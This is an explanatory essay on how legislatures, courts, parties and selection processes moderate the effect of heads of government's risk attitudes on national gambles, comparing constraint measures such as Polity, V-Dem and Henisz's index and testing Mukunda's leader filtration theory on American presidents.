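# How institutional constraints change the effect of leaders' traits on national risk-taking

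## What it means for institutions to moderate a leader's traits

Heads of government differ in how much risk they will accept. Political scientists, economists and historians disagree about how much these differences affect state decisions, and much of the disagreement concerns the role of institutions: the legislatures, courts, parties, armies and ministries whose cooperation a leader needs. If a bold leader and a cautious one held the same office in the same country at the same moment, and nobody could stop either of them, the bold one might start a war that the cautious one would avoid. But if other people could block the decision or remove the leader, the two might adopt nearly the same policy.

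No one can make that comparison directly, but some pairs of rulers come close. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, compare Saddam Hussein of Iraq with Hafiz al-Asad of Syria, two dictators whose states shared an ideology, many internal problems and several enemies. Saddam attacked Iran in 1980 because he feared its revolution, and Kuwait in 1990 to escape economic hardship. Asad sent troops into Lebanon in 1976 only after every other option had failed, and in the early 1980s he threatened Jordan several times but backed down each time. When Soviet power collapsed, both men concluded that the United States and Israel would press them harder. Saddam responded by seizing Kuwait, and Asad by joining the American-led coalition against him.

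The comparison is suggestive evidence about rulers who face few checks. But Byman and Pollack infer each man's appetite for risk largely from the behavior it is supposed to explain. Only in a footnote do they propose a better method, which is to look at how a leader handled similar circumstances before taking power. They also concede that their cases are mostly wars. The larger gap for the question of constraint is that they don't compare a second pair of leaders who differed as much in temperament but governed under strong institutions.

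### Terms

A leader trait is a lasting personal characteristic that a leader brings into office, such as an attitude to risk, a need for power or the influence of a formative experience. A leader effect is the part of a national outcome that changes when the leader changes, whatever trait causes it. National risk-taking is a state's choice of actions whose possible results vary widely and include disaster, such as an invasion, an escalation in a crisis or a radical economic experiment.

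Executive constraint is the power of other actors to block, delay, punish or remove the head of government. Political scientists call it horizontal when other institutions and elites hold that power, and vertical when voters or the wider public do. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy.

A moderator is a condition that makes the effect of one thing on another larger or smaller. Institutions moderate a leader's traits if the same trait affects national policy more under some institutions than under others. Byman and Pollack hypothesize that the more power one leader holds, the more that leader's personality and preferences matter. Their most extreme example is the Russian tsar, of whom the diplomat Friedrich von Gentz wrote in 1818, "What he dreams of at night he can carry out in the morning."

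Regimes differ in how closely the leader's position resembles the tsar's. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no organised group can remove him. An elite-constrained autocracy also lacks free elections, but a party, junta or other group of insiders can punish or remove the leader. In *Against the Führerprinzip*, an essay criticising the cult of the strong leader, Brown calls a more collective leadership a lesser evil than personal dictatorship. Democracies add elections and, usually, legislatures and courts with powers of their own.

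The labels are only a first approximation. Greenstein, in *Presidents, Their Styles and Their Leadership*, describes the United States as close to the democracy one would design to let the top leader's personal qualities affect outcomes. The separation of powers that checks an American president also gives the office powers of its own, such as the veto. But Congress mostly led on policy until the 1930s, so how much a president's personality can matter has changed under the same constitution. Leaders also have some room, within the limits of their regime, to raise or lower the constraint they face. Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, call this room agency space.

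### From great men to conditional answers

People debated how much leaders matter long before anyone studied the question statistically. As Jones and Olken (2005) recount in *Do Leaders Matter?*, the historian Thomas Carlyle treated certain individuals as the decisive causes of history. Karl Marx thought leaders could choose only among options that history had already fixed, and Leo Tolstoy gave them even less choice. The German sociologist Max Weber thought a charismatic leader could have a large influence of his own if neither the bureaucracy nor traditional norms stood in the way.

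The moderation hypothesis developed from Weber's answer, but his idea of charisma complicates it. Byman and Pollack use that idea to explain how some leaders overcome institutions that would have stopped anyone else. If charisma can weaken a constraint, then the constraint's strength depends partly on the leader, and researchers cannot treat it as a fixed feature of the country.

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the American political scientist Fred Greenstein divided the old dispute into two questions that can be asked about a particular case. The first is whether the situation leaves room for a single person to change it, and the second is whether a different person in the same position would have acted in the same way. To answer the second, he recommended imagining how the other people available at the time would have behaved. If they would all have done the same, the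 leader's personality is not needed to explain the event, even though someone had to make the decision. On the first question, he warned against circular reasoning, since the fact that one man transformed a situation cannot be used as proof that it was open to change.

In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, sent a task force to retake them. According to Byman and Pollack, the Foreign Office advised against sending it, defence officials doubted that it could succeed, the treasury feared the cost and the United States pushed for a diplomatic settlement. Another prime minister might well have negotiated. Britain was a democracy with strong institutions, but the doubters in the ministries could only advise Thatcher. Advisers constrain a leader when they can block a decision or punish the leader for making it.

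### Leader effects, trait effects and moderation

Studies of leaders measure several things that readers often confuse. The leader effect is how much growth rates, wars or policies change when one person replaces another. A trait effect is how well a measured feature of the leader, such as combat experience, predicts what the leader's state will do. Moderation is how much either effect differs between institutional settings.

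A simple equation keeps them apart. Let R be the risk a state takes, T the leader's trait and C the strength of executive constraint:

R = a + bT + cC + dTC + other influences

The coefficient b gives the effect of the trait where constraint is zero, and c gives the effect of constraint under a leader whose trait is average (T = 0). The coefficient d measures moderation, because one extra unit of the trait changes national risk by b + dC. If d has the opposite sign to b, constraint weakens the trait's effect. A finding that constrained governments start fewer wars on average is about c. It is compatible with a d of zero, in which case bold leaders would still be more warlike than cautious ones by the same margin at every level of constraint. The leader effect has no coefficient of its own. It includes the trait's contribution and all the "other influences" that come and go with the leader.

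That last category is large, so a big leader effect does not show that psychology caused it. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020), in *Studying Leaders and Elites*, a review of research on politicians' biographies, list four routes from a leader's background to a decision: beliefs and values, competence and skills, material interests, and how others perceive the leader. Military service, for example, may have made a head of government readier to use force, made him better at using it, or given him a reputation for toughness that changes how rivals treat him. All three effects would appear as a difference between him and his successor, but only the first is a matter of temperament. A trait can also be correlated with an outcome without causing it. If a country picks a veteran because war is approaching, veterans and war would be correlated even if service had changed nobody's judgment.

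The best-known studies measure different effects. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis found a trait effect in the structured biographies they built of more than 2,400 world leaders. According to Batten Reports' *Why Leaders Fight*, an account of their book of the same name, certain traumatic experiences earlier in life correlated strongly with the use of violence against neighbouring states. Jones and Olken found that leaders affected economic growth in autocracies, but they detected no such effect in democracies. This is evidence that constraint moderates the leader effect. They did not measure leaders' personalities, so extending the result to risk attitudes is an inference.

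A weak result for one trait is also limited evidence about leaders' other traits. Krcmaric and colleagues report that some studies connect leaders' education with economic growth, while others find little or no relation between having a university degree and conduct in office. Leaders might still differ greatly in ways that a degree does not reflect.

### Selection, restraint and removal

Institutions can narrow the gap in risk-taking between bold and cautious leaders in three ways. First, parties, electorates or ruling committees may screen out most candidates with extreme traits, a process known as filtration. Second, a legislature, court, cabinet or general staff may block or weaken a sitting leader's plans. Third, voters or colleagues may remove a leader after a failure, before he can gamble again.

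Jones and Olken point out that the channels are hard to tell apart because democracies differ from autocracies in all of them at once. The channels also overlap. A leader who expects to lose office after a failed gamble may never propose it, so the threat of removal can restrain the leader without leaving any visible trace.

### A worked example of pass-through

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration; no study has estimated them. The risk a state takes is R = kT, where T is the leader's trait and k is the pass-through, the share of a leader's departure from the average that reaches national policy. The trait follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A national gamble happens when R exceeds 1.6.

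With weak constraint and k = 0.8, a gamble requires a leader at least 2 standard deviations bolder than average, since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the threshold for a gamble. About 2.3 per cent of leaders, or one in 44, are that bold. If stronger institutions halve the pass-through to 0.4, a gamble requires a leader at least 4 standard deviations bolder than average, and only about 0.003 per cent of leaders, roughly one in 32,000, are that bold. For comparison, the table also includes an ordinary risk, which happens when R exceeds 0.4.

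| Illustrative outcome | k = 0.8 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of national risk | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of leaders who take an ordinary risk (R above 0.4) | 31% | 16% |
| Share of leaders who take a gamble (R above 1.6) | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Halving the pass-through halves the typical departure from the average and roughly halves the number of leaders who take ordinary risks, but it makes gambles about 700 times rarer. A study of everyday policy could therefore find that institutions have a moderate influence on leaders, even if those institutions are almost the whole reason the country avoids catastrophic gambles.

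The factor of 700 depends on the thin tails of the bell curve. If extreme personalities are more common among rulers than the curve implies, which is plausible where rulers take power by coup, the protection is smaller. The factor also depends on k staying constant, and a leader who can dismiss his opponents can raise k.

Selection is easy to mistake for restraint because both can produce the same results. If k stays at 0.8 but a party screens its candidates so that the spread of traits among those who reach office is half as wide, national risk again has a standard deviation of 0.4, and gambles again fall to 0.003 per cent. Nobody in this second country restrains the leader, but that would show only if an extreme candidate got through the screening and then met no resistance. Comparing leaders with their successors does not reliably distinguish selection from restraint either. Jones and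 Olken note that when successive leaders are much alike, a change of leader may produce no detectable change in the outcome even though leaders do affect it.

### Constraints and the status quo

Pass-through applies to caution as well as recklessness. A leader 2 standard deviations more cautious than average would lower national risk by 1.6 units from its usual level if k = 0.8, but by only 0.8 units if k = 0.4. Zero in this example is the course the state would follow under an average leader, which is not necessarily safe. Byman and Pollack similarly argue that institutional checks make it hard for democratic leaders to push their countries far from the existing course. They count this as an advantage because it makes these leaders predictable to their allies.

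Institutions' tendency to keep a country on its existing course is less of an advantage when that course is dangerous. Before the First World War, Kaiser Wilhelm II began to build a German battle fleet that Britain saw as a threat. A coalition of industrialists and naval officers formed around the programme, and Byman and Pollack argue that it made it hard for Germany to back away from its rivalry with Britain.

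Asad's career shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since his caution became Syrian policy only when his colleagues could no longer overrule it. In September 1970, before his own coup, he was the only member of the Syrian leadership to oppose invading Jordan, which he considered too risky, and Syria invaded anyway. Once he ruled, the rest of the top leadership urged him for years to move against his ambitious brother Rif'at, but he held off until Rif'at tried to seize the government in 1984.

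Constraints favor the status quo most strongly when they give other actors the power to block and delay a leader's decisions. Actors who can punish or remove a leader can also force him to abandon a policy he wants to continue. By 1982 Iran had recovered the territory Iraq had taken, but Ayatollah Khomeini continued the war for six more years in the hope of overthrowing Saddam Hussein. Leading figures in Tehran came to oppose the war, but Khomeini's hold on the population let him ignore them, and he accepted peace only after Iran's armies had collapsed along the front in 1988.

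## How executive constraints are measured

To test whether constraints weaken the effect of a leader's traits, researchers need a measure of constraint for each country and year. Some measures are based on the constitution and the number of seats each party holds. Others are based on country experts' judgments of how much resistance the leader meets in practice. The two types give different results when institutions stay in place but the people in them stop resisting the leader.

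### Polity's seven-point item

The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group in Virginia, maintains Polity, a dataset on political regimes. According to the group's *The Polity Project*, the dataset runs from 1800 to 2018 and covers every major state with at least 500,000 people, currently 167 countries. The group's analysts rate six aspects of how rulers gain office, how far others limit them and how groups compete for power. They then summarise the ratings in a score from −10 to +10.

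Executive constraint is one of the six aspects that Polity IV measures, and it is scored from 1 to 7. WeSISpedia's *Executive Constraints Concept. Polity IV* defines it as the extent of institutionalized limits on a chief executive's decisions, whether the executive is one person or a group. Each odd score has its own description, and the even scores are for cases in between.

| Code | Label | Typical situation |
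|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited authority | The leader rules by decree or ignores the constitution |
| 3 | Slight to moderate limitation | A legislature or council sometimes blocks or delays a measure |
| 5 | Substantial limitations | The legislature often changes or defeats proposals, but the leader remains stronger |
| 7 | Parity or subordination | Other bodies match or exceed the leader's power, as where parliament can dismiss the prime minister |

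Polity's coders count limits imposed by a ruling party, a council of nobles or an army as well as by a parliament, so the item can also measure constraints on leaders in autocracies. They leave out irregular threats such as coups and assassinations, although fear of a coup may restrain a dictator more than any committee does.

The codes rank countries but don't measure the distance between them. Many regressions nevertheless treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. If constraints tighten mostly in the last two steps, estimates of how much they moderate the effect of leaders' traits will be wrong at both ends of the scale. Using Polity's overall score instead is worse, because that score also reflects how competitive politics is.

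### V-Dem's indices and its measurement model

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on the judgement of many more people. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 4,200 scholars and other experts as contributors. The data cover 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025.

Two of V-Dem's indices measure constraints on the executive, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The legislative index combines four questions about whether the legislature questions officials in practice, whether it would investigate them if they broke the law, whether other bodies, such as auditors and prosecutors, would investigate them, and whether opposition parties can take part in oversight. The judicial index combines five questions about whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys court rulings, and whether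 the courts are independent.

V-Dem's steering committee reports that five or more experts typically rate each indicator. A plain average of their answers would mislead, because one expert's "usually" may be another's "sometimes". V-Dem therefore uses a model from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed to score exams. Let z be the true strength of legislative investigations in one country and year. Expert r perceives

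β(r) × z + error

where β(r) is the expert's reliability. The expert then picks category k if the perceived value falls between two personal thresholds, τ(r, k−1) and τ(r, k). The model estimates the true values, the reliabilities and the thresholds together.

If one expert gives a legislature 3 out of 4 and another gives it 2, but the second also scores other legislatures lower than everyone else does, the model attributes much of the gap to the second expert's strictness. To allow these comparisons, V-Dem asks some experts to rate several countries or short descriptions of invented ones. It then combines the scores for separate questions into an index, with a range of uncertainty around the best estimate.

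### Veto players, distance and cohesion

Veto-player theory assesses how constrained a leader is on a particular decision. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis asks which policies could replace the status quo if every veto player had to agree. The smaller this set of policies, the more constrained the leader. Its size depends on the number of veto players, the distance between their preferences, and how far the members of a collective veto player, such as a party or chamber, agree with one another.

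A leader can face many veto players and still be little constrained, because the constraint depends on what those players want. Suppose national risk is scored from 0 to 10, the status quo is 5, the leader wants 9, and each player prefers the option closest to its own ideal. A party with a veto that wants 7 will accept 9, since 9 is no further from 7 than 5 is, and the leader gets everything. A party that wants 6 will accept nothing above 7, and a party that wants 4 will accept no increase. Adding a second veto player who wants 8 changes none of these results.

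How much a chamber constrains a leader also depends on its cohesion. If its members want very different things and decide by majority, a leader can look for a different majority for each proposal and may then move policy further than the average member's position would suggest. The theory is precise, but using it requires knowing what each actor wants, and researchers rarely know this on questions of war or secret weapons.

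### Henisz's index of political constraints

Witold Henisz, of the Wharton business school, avoided that difficulty by assuming that preferences are random. According to the appendix he quotes in *Codebook 2005* (2016), his index uses only the number of independent veto points and the distribution of preferences among the actors who hold them. It leaves out control of the agenda, decision costs and the relative authority of each body.

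*The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000) derives its measure of constraint from a model that places the status quo and each actor's ideal policy at random points on a line from 0 to 1. Constraint equals 1 minus the expected range of new policies that all the actors prefer to the status quo.

With no veto player, the executive can choose any policy, so Henisz sets constraint at 0.

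With one veto player, such as a single legislative chamber, the line has three points: the executive, the legislature and the status quo. On average, the points lie at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. One time in three, the status quo is in the middle, so the executive and the legislature want to move in opposite directions and can't agree on any change. Two times in three, the status quo is at one end, say at 1/4. The nearer actor, at 1/2, will then accept anything up to 3/4, so the range of agreement is 1/2. The expected range is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and constraint is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, or 0.67.

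With two veto players there are four points, at 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The status quo is at one end half the time, and the range of agreement is then 2/5. The expected range is 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5, so constraint is 0.80. For m veto players besides the executive, where m is at least 1, the same reasoning gives

P = 1 − 4 / [(m + 2)(m + 3)]

The first veto player adds 0.67 to the index and the second adds only 0.13. Henisz used a fuller version of the index for his 2000 paper. According to the QoG Institute's *Political Constraints Index V*, this version also counts the judiciary and sub-federal governments. With two legislative chambers, that makes four veto players and a maximum score of 0.90.

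Henisz then adjusts for party. If the executive's party holds every seat in a chamber, that chamber is no longer an independent veto point. A system with one chamber falls from 0.67 to 0, and a system with two chambers, one of them wholly aligned, falls from 0.80 to 0.67. For ordinary majorities he uses F, the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. If A is the value under complete alignment and I the value under complete independence, then

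Legislature aligned with the executive: P = A + F(I − A)

Legislature opposed to the executive: P = A + (1 − F)(I − A)

In a single chamber of 100 where the president's party has 90 seats and a rival has 10, F is 0.18 and constraint is 0.12. If the president's party has only 60 seats, F rises to 0.48 and constraint to 0.32, which makes sense because a small majority is harder to hold together. But if the president's opponents hold the 60 seats, constraint is 0.34, almost the same. In a closely divided two-party system, the index barely changes with control of the legislature, even though it adjusts for party alignment.

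### Counting checks, and measuring personal rule

The Database of Political Institutions, created by World Bank economists, includes a simpler count called "checks". A country without competitive elections gets 1, for the executive alone. In countries with competitive elections, the count rises with the number of independent legislative chambers in presidential systems and the number of coalition parties whose votes the government needs in parliamentary systems. It also rises if a coalition party is closer to the opposition than to the prime minister's party on economic policy. The count is transparent and easy to reproduce, but it gives nearly all dictatorships the same score.

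For *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz coded eight features of dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 to measure how they differ. These include whether the ruler personally controls the security services, gives high office to loyalists, chooses the party's executive committee, purges officers without trial or has created his own paramilitary force. A statistical model combines the features into a personalism score. The score can change from year to year under the same ruler, so researchers can use it to track a dictator as he gradually frees himself from his colleagues.

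Several of these features are things the ruler has done. A purge, for example, happens only if the ruler wants one and nobody can stop him. A ruler with equal power but less ambition might score lower, so an index meant to measure constraints on the ruler partly measures his traits.

Our World in Data's *Presidentialism index* (2026) describes V-Dem's presidentialism index as an estimate of how far the executive is unconstrained by the legislature, the judiciary, the electoral management body and other oversight. Unlike on most V-Dem indices, a higher score means a worse situation. The index does not measure whether a politburo or a group of generals could remove the leader.

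### Where the measures disagree

The choice of measure can determine which of two leaders is rated as more constrained. One might govern a state with competitive elections, two legislative chambers and a high court, but with a ruling party that approves whatever the leader proposes. The other might govern a state with a single legal party and no opposition, but with a party committee that can overrule or dismiss the leader.

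| Measure | Many formal checks, compliant ruling party | One party, strong insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Henisz's index | Low if the ruling party has nearly all the seats, moderate if its majority is narrow | 0 |
| Database of Political Institutions, checks | Usually above 1 | 1 |
| V-Dem, legislative constraints | Low, if experts notice that oversight has stopped | Low |
| Polity, executive constraints | Depends on how coders judge practice | Can be well above 1 |
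| Personalism index | No score, since it covers only dictatorships | Low personalism |

A count of elected veto players can miss constraints on leaders in autocracies. In 1970 the rest of Syria's leadership overruled Hafiz al-Asad on invading Jordan, but such a count would not include them. A study that relied on it would put rulers with powerful colleagues in the same category as rulers without them. If traits matter only for rulers without powerful colleagues, the study would report a weaker effect for the two groups combined.

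Seat shares do not show whether a party is compliant or whether its members would ever vote against their leader. Experts can observe this only when members have a reason to disagree. A legislature that agrees with a cautious leader for ten years may look obedient simply because it has had nothing to object to.

### The United States and China in the newest data

The United States in 2025 resembles the first state in that its formal institutions remained in place while experts judged that they restrained the president much less. On V-Dem's legislative index, Nord and colleagues report a fall from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, the lowest level in over 100 years. They call this a loss of one-third, although it is 29 per cent by these figures. The judicial index fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. These figures come from the 2026 edition. V-Dem recalculates every past year for each edition, so a 2024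 value from the 2025 edition may not be comparable.

Two questions in the legislative index account for much of the fall. Between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4, the score for legislative investigations dropped from 3.7 to 2.3 and the score for executive oversight from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues attribute both declines to Congress, but V-Dem's steering committee explains that executive oversight concerns bodies other than the legislature. The dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, which Nord and colleagues mention separately, fits that question better. Part of the fall in "legislative" constraint may therefore reflect weaker constraints within the executive branch.

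Polity's rating is much harsher. The Center for Systemic Peace gives the United States a 1 for executive constraint ("Unlimited Executive Authority") from 20 January 2025, and an overall score of 0, compared with +5 in 2020 and +8 in 2021. It had already cut the constraint score from 7 to 6 in 2019 because the executive systematically rejected congressional oversight, according to a notice quoted in the blog post *USA Downgraded from Democracy to Anocracy (“Part Democracy and Part Dictatorship”)*.

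A code of 1 is difficult to reconcile with Polity's description of that category. Nord and colleagues report that four federal judges ruled against the president's orders targeting law firms, and that the Supreme Court also imposed restrictions on him. He responded to the Court by imposing a 10 per cent tariff under another law, so the courts restrained him only partly. Polity's recent codes are also less authoritative than its older ones, because the project lost its US government funding in February 2020 and its public data stop at 2018. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* leaves Polity out of its charts for these reasons.

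The value from Henisz's formula would hardly have changed. With both chambers almost evenly divided between two parties, F is close to 0.5, and the value for a president facing two chambers is about 0.4 whichever party controls them.

Nord and colleagues publish no separate legislative or judicial score for China, but they do publish the liberal component, which combines those two indices with a third on civil liberties and equality before the law. In 2025 it was 0.14 for China and 0.75 for the United States, a gap many times larger than the uncertainty in either figure. On Polity's item, however, the United States scores 1, the bottom of the scale, so China cannot rank below it. The two measures therefore conflict on which leader has more freedom to take risks. Neither reveals much about China's party insiders, since the liberal component does not cover them.

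### Leaders' reputations and expert judgement

Experts who consider a leader reckless may rate the country's institutions as weak for that reason alone. This error would be especially damaging to research on whether constraints moderate the effect of leaders' traits. Experts would move countries into the weak-constraint group whenever bold leaders took office, leaving mostly cautious leaders in the strong-constraint group. Because the boldest leaders account for most gambles, boldness would then appear to matter more where constraints are weak, even if institutions had never restrained any leader.

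In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings of democracy with indicators that anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections. These indicators showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, and Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss subtler forms of erosion. According to the encyclopedia entry *V-Dem Democracy Indices*, they found no evidence that bias in their expert ratings had changed over time.

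The latest data give V-Dem some further support. In a commentary in the 2026 report, V-Dem researchers note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score from 2024 to 2025. General gloom among experts should have lowered more scores. The steering committee also argues that a large drop typically means that several experts independently reached the same view.

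These replies address the charge of worldwide pessimism better than the problem of reputation. The experts on one country read the same newspapers and watch the same leader. If they all lower their ratings because of his character, the measurement model will count their agreement as evidence, because it corrects for differences between experts but not for errors they share. Researchers can reduce this risk by using the score from before the leader took office, or by checking whether the result holds with a measure based on party seats. But neither measure captures what the leader has done to his opponents since taking office.

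### War, secrecy and emergencies

General indices describe how a government works overall, but a national gamble is often a single decision in an area with its own rules. Researchers could have learned little from a high score for Britain's legislature about Margaret Thatcher's power to deploy the armed forces in 1982. She could legally send a task force to the Falklands without a vote in parliament, because ministers exercised the Crown's prerogative over deployments.

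The number of people a leader must persuade also depends on whether he can act before the legislature votes. An American president who wants money for a new programme needs a majority in both chambers. If he has already begun a military operation, Congress normally has to pass a measure to stop him, and he can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with all 100 senators voting, the support of 34 is enough to keep the operation going. Henisz's index cannot reflect this difference because it omits control of the agenda.

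Neither approach accounts for secret programmes. Legislators cannot block a programme they have not heard of, and the experts who rate their oversight have probably not heard of it either. Emergencies also make the date of measurement matter. Henisz codes each country as of 1 January, as the QoG Institute notes, and V-Dem as of 31 December. For a war that began in March 2025, Henisz's value for that year would predate the change of American president that January. V-Dem's would date from nine months after the war began, when emergency laws might already have weakened the legislature. A careless researcher using V-Dem's value would then mistake a consequence of the war for one of its causes.

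Some researchers have therefore coded war powers separately. *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004* (2010), by Wolfgang Wagner, Dirk Peters and Cosima Glahn, recorded whether a government needed parliament's approval before sending troops abroad. Germany required such approval and Britain did not, and a measure that codes both as strong democracies misses this difference. *Parliamentary War Powers* (2010), a survey by Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall of 25 European parliaments around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also considered powers over money and information.

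These datasets come closer to the decision that matters, but a legal right to vote only gives a legislature the opportunity to refuse. Under the same legal rule, a prime minister with a disciplined majority may win every vote, while another may drop a plan because he expects to lose. The datasets also cover only the sending of troops, and a government may never need such a vote to start a covert operation or a secret weapons programme.

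## How institutions select leaders before they restrain them

The Polity, V-Dem and Henisz indices all measure how strongly other people can resist a leader already in office. Institutions also matter earlier, when parties, committees and voters decide who can hold office. If they admit only people who would make similar choices, replacing the leader will have little effect, even where nobody can overrule the leader.

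### Leader filtration theory

In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, Mukunda calls this idea leader filtration theory and divides it into two stages. In the first, an organisation evaluates a pool of candidates and drops those who don't fit, until the people left are so alike that it hardly matters which of them wins. In the second, the winner faces constraints from inside and outside the organisation. Mukunda expects leaders to have a very large individual impact when they have bypassed the first stage and face weak constraints in the second.

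According to Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln*, Mukunda defines a leader's impact as the gap between what happened and what would have happened under the person most likely to have held the office instead. A filtered leader can therefore be powerful and successful and still have little impact. In Fortune's *Do presidents need experience?* (2012), Mukunda gives the example of General Electric, which watched its managers for 20 to 25 years before choosing a chief executive from five finalists. He doubts that the other four could have differed much from the winner.

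In *The making of a stellar president* (2012), Mukunda explains to Koch that long evaluation makes candidates alike in two ways. Some people change themselves to meet the criteria, and those who don't meet them are eliminated. Only elimination is selection in the strict sense, but an observer who sees only the winners can't tell the two processes apart.

An unfiltered leader gets the job without that long evaluation, for example by winning an election as a newcomer or by succeeding a president who has died. Longer scrutiny might have removed a reckless candidate, or one with an unusual idea that turned out to be right. The theory predicts that unfiltered leaders will be over-represented among both the best and the worst leaders. Mukunda expects more of them to be among the worst than the best because, as he says in NPR's *Decision Time*, there are many more ways to fail than to succeed.

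A short evaluation may also favour certain extreme traits, rather than just fail to screen them out. Mukunda notes in *Picking Presidents* that narcissists tend to impress people at a first meeting but tire them over time.

### The test on American presidents

Mukunda classified 40 American presidents as filtered or unfiltered and looked up their places in a ranking based on historians' judgements. Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, report that seven of the top ten were unfiltered, including Lincoln and both Roosevelts, and so were eight of the bottom ten, including Warren Harding and Andrew Johnson. NPR gives the total number of unfiltered presidents as 19, so only four of the 20 in the middle can have been unfiltered. (For Britain, Mukunda counts at most three unfiltered prime ministers since 1832.)

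If the 19 had been ranked at random, 15 or more would land in the top ten or bottom ten only about once in 1,600 tries. Forty presidents are a small sample, but if the classification is sound, chance is a poor explanation for a pattern this strong.

Mukunda's classification of presidents as filtered or unfiltered is harder to defend. Whitford and Elkind give the dividing line as eight years in national elective office, but that rule alone cannot produce Mukunda's list. He counts James Polk, John Tyler, Andrew Johnson and Franklin Pierce as unfiltered, although the first three had each spent more than 12 years in Congress and Pierce about nine. He also counts Bill Clinton, who had never held national office before becoming president, as filtered.

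Mukunda has reasons for some of these exceptions. He told the blogger Eric Barker, in *Extended Interview*, that a vice-president picked for reasons unrelated to ability is unfiltered if the president then dies. That would cover Tyler and Johnson. Harry Truman also succeeded a president who died, but *Picking Presidents* treats him as filtered because party leaders chose him in 1944 expecting that Franklin Roosevelt would not survive the term. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on someone judging a party's motives when they already know how the presidency turned out. Moving only the four long-serving members of Congress to the filtered group raises the probability of such a lopsided result by chance from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 40.

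Hindsight affects the ranking too. Henderson and Gochenour (2012), in *War and Presidential Greatness*, analysed scores that 65 historians gave to presidents and found that the share of Americans killed in war during a presidency strongly predicted a high score. The relation was weaker but remained without Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. Their coding involves some discretion, since they count Revolutionary War deaths for Washington, who fought that war before he was president, but don't count Second World War deaths for Eisenhower. Still, if historians reward presidents for the size of the events they lived through, the ranking is a poor measure of what each president added to those events. It is especially poor for studying risk, since a president who avoids a war gets little credit for it.

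Mukunda's case studies fit his definition of impact better, because he considers what the most likely alternative leader would have done. Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, bought Louisiana from Napoleon in 1803. Fortune's *Jefferson and Lincoln* (2013) argues that John Adams or James Madison would probably have been president otherwise, and both supported the purchase. William Seward was the expected Republican nominee in 1860, and he later advised Lincoln to ignore the seceding Southern states. Lincoln instead sent supplies to the besieged garrison at Fort Sumter, the Confederates fired first, and a divided North united behind the war. Mukunda thinks there might have been no war under Seward.

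The British cases also involve the second stage. Mukunda finds that when Neville Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, differed from his likely replacements over Germany, British policy followed the replacements' preferences. Winston Churchill's unusual preferences, by contrast, determined policy once he took office. Both men held the same office under the same constitution, so formal checks cannot explain the difference. But Churchill took over in May 1940, as Germany was invading France, and the emergency may have freed him as much as his unusual career did.

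Mukunda also examined eight famously consequential dictators, soldiers, business leaders and scientists, and would classify all of them as unfiltered. Because he chose them for their impact, these cases cannot be used to estimate how many unfiltered leaders had no lasting impact.

James Buchanan, whom most historians rank as the worst president, is an awkward case for Mukunda's theory because he was among the most filtered. Mukunda argues that the filter itself was faulty. A Democratic nominee needed two-thirds of the delegates, so Southern delegates could reject anyone who opposed slavery, and they got a president who declared himself powerless to stop secession. This kind of explanation could account for almost any filtered leader's failure unless the fault in the filter can be identified beforehand. In Buchanan's case it could have been, since the two-thirds rule was public. A filter makes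 leaders more alike by favoring whatever the selectors want, which may itself be disastrous.

### Why a trait looks weak when leaders barely differ

Selection can also mislead researchers who study leaders' traits statistically, through a problem called restricted range. If nearly everyone in office has the same attitude to risk, that attitude can explain little of the variation in what their governments do, even if it strongly affects each decision.

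An invented example shows its size. The example extends the earlier pass-through formula to R = kT + e, where e is everything else that affects risk and has a standard deviation of 0.6. A researcher studies 25 leaders in each of three groups of countries. The first group has loose selection and weak restraint. The second has equally weak restraint, but its selection cuts the spread of the trait to a quarter of that in the first. The third selects as loosely as the first but restrains leaders four times as strongly.

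| | Loose filter, weak restraint | Tight filter, weak restraint | Loose filter, strong restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the trait | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| True pass-through, k | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of variance in national risk due to the trait | 64% | 10% | 10% |
| Standard error of the estimate of k | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| k divided by its standard error | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
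| Rise in national risk if a leader with T = 2 takes office | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and researchers usually call an effect significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The effect is clear in the first group. In the other two, a typical study would report no significant effect of the trait, and the trait would account for the same 10 per cent of the variance.

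The last row shows where those two groups differ. If an unusually bold leader does win office in the country with the tight filter, he raises national risk by 1.6, the same amount as in the country with no protection.

### Routes to power that favour risk-takers

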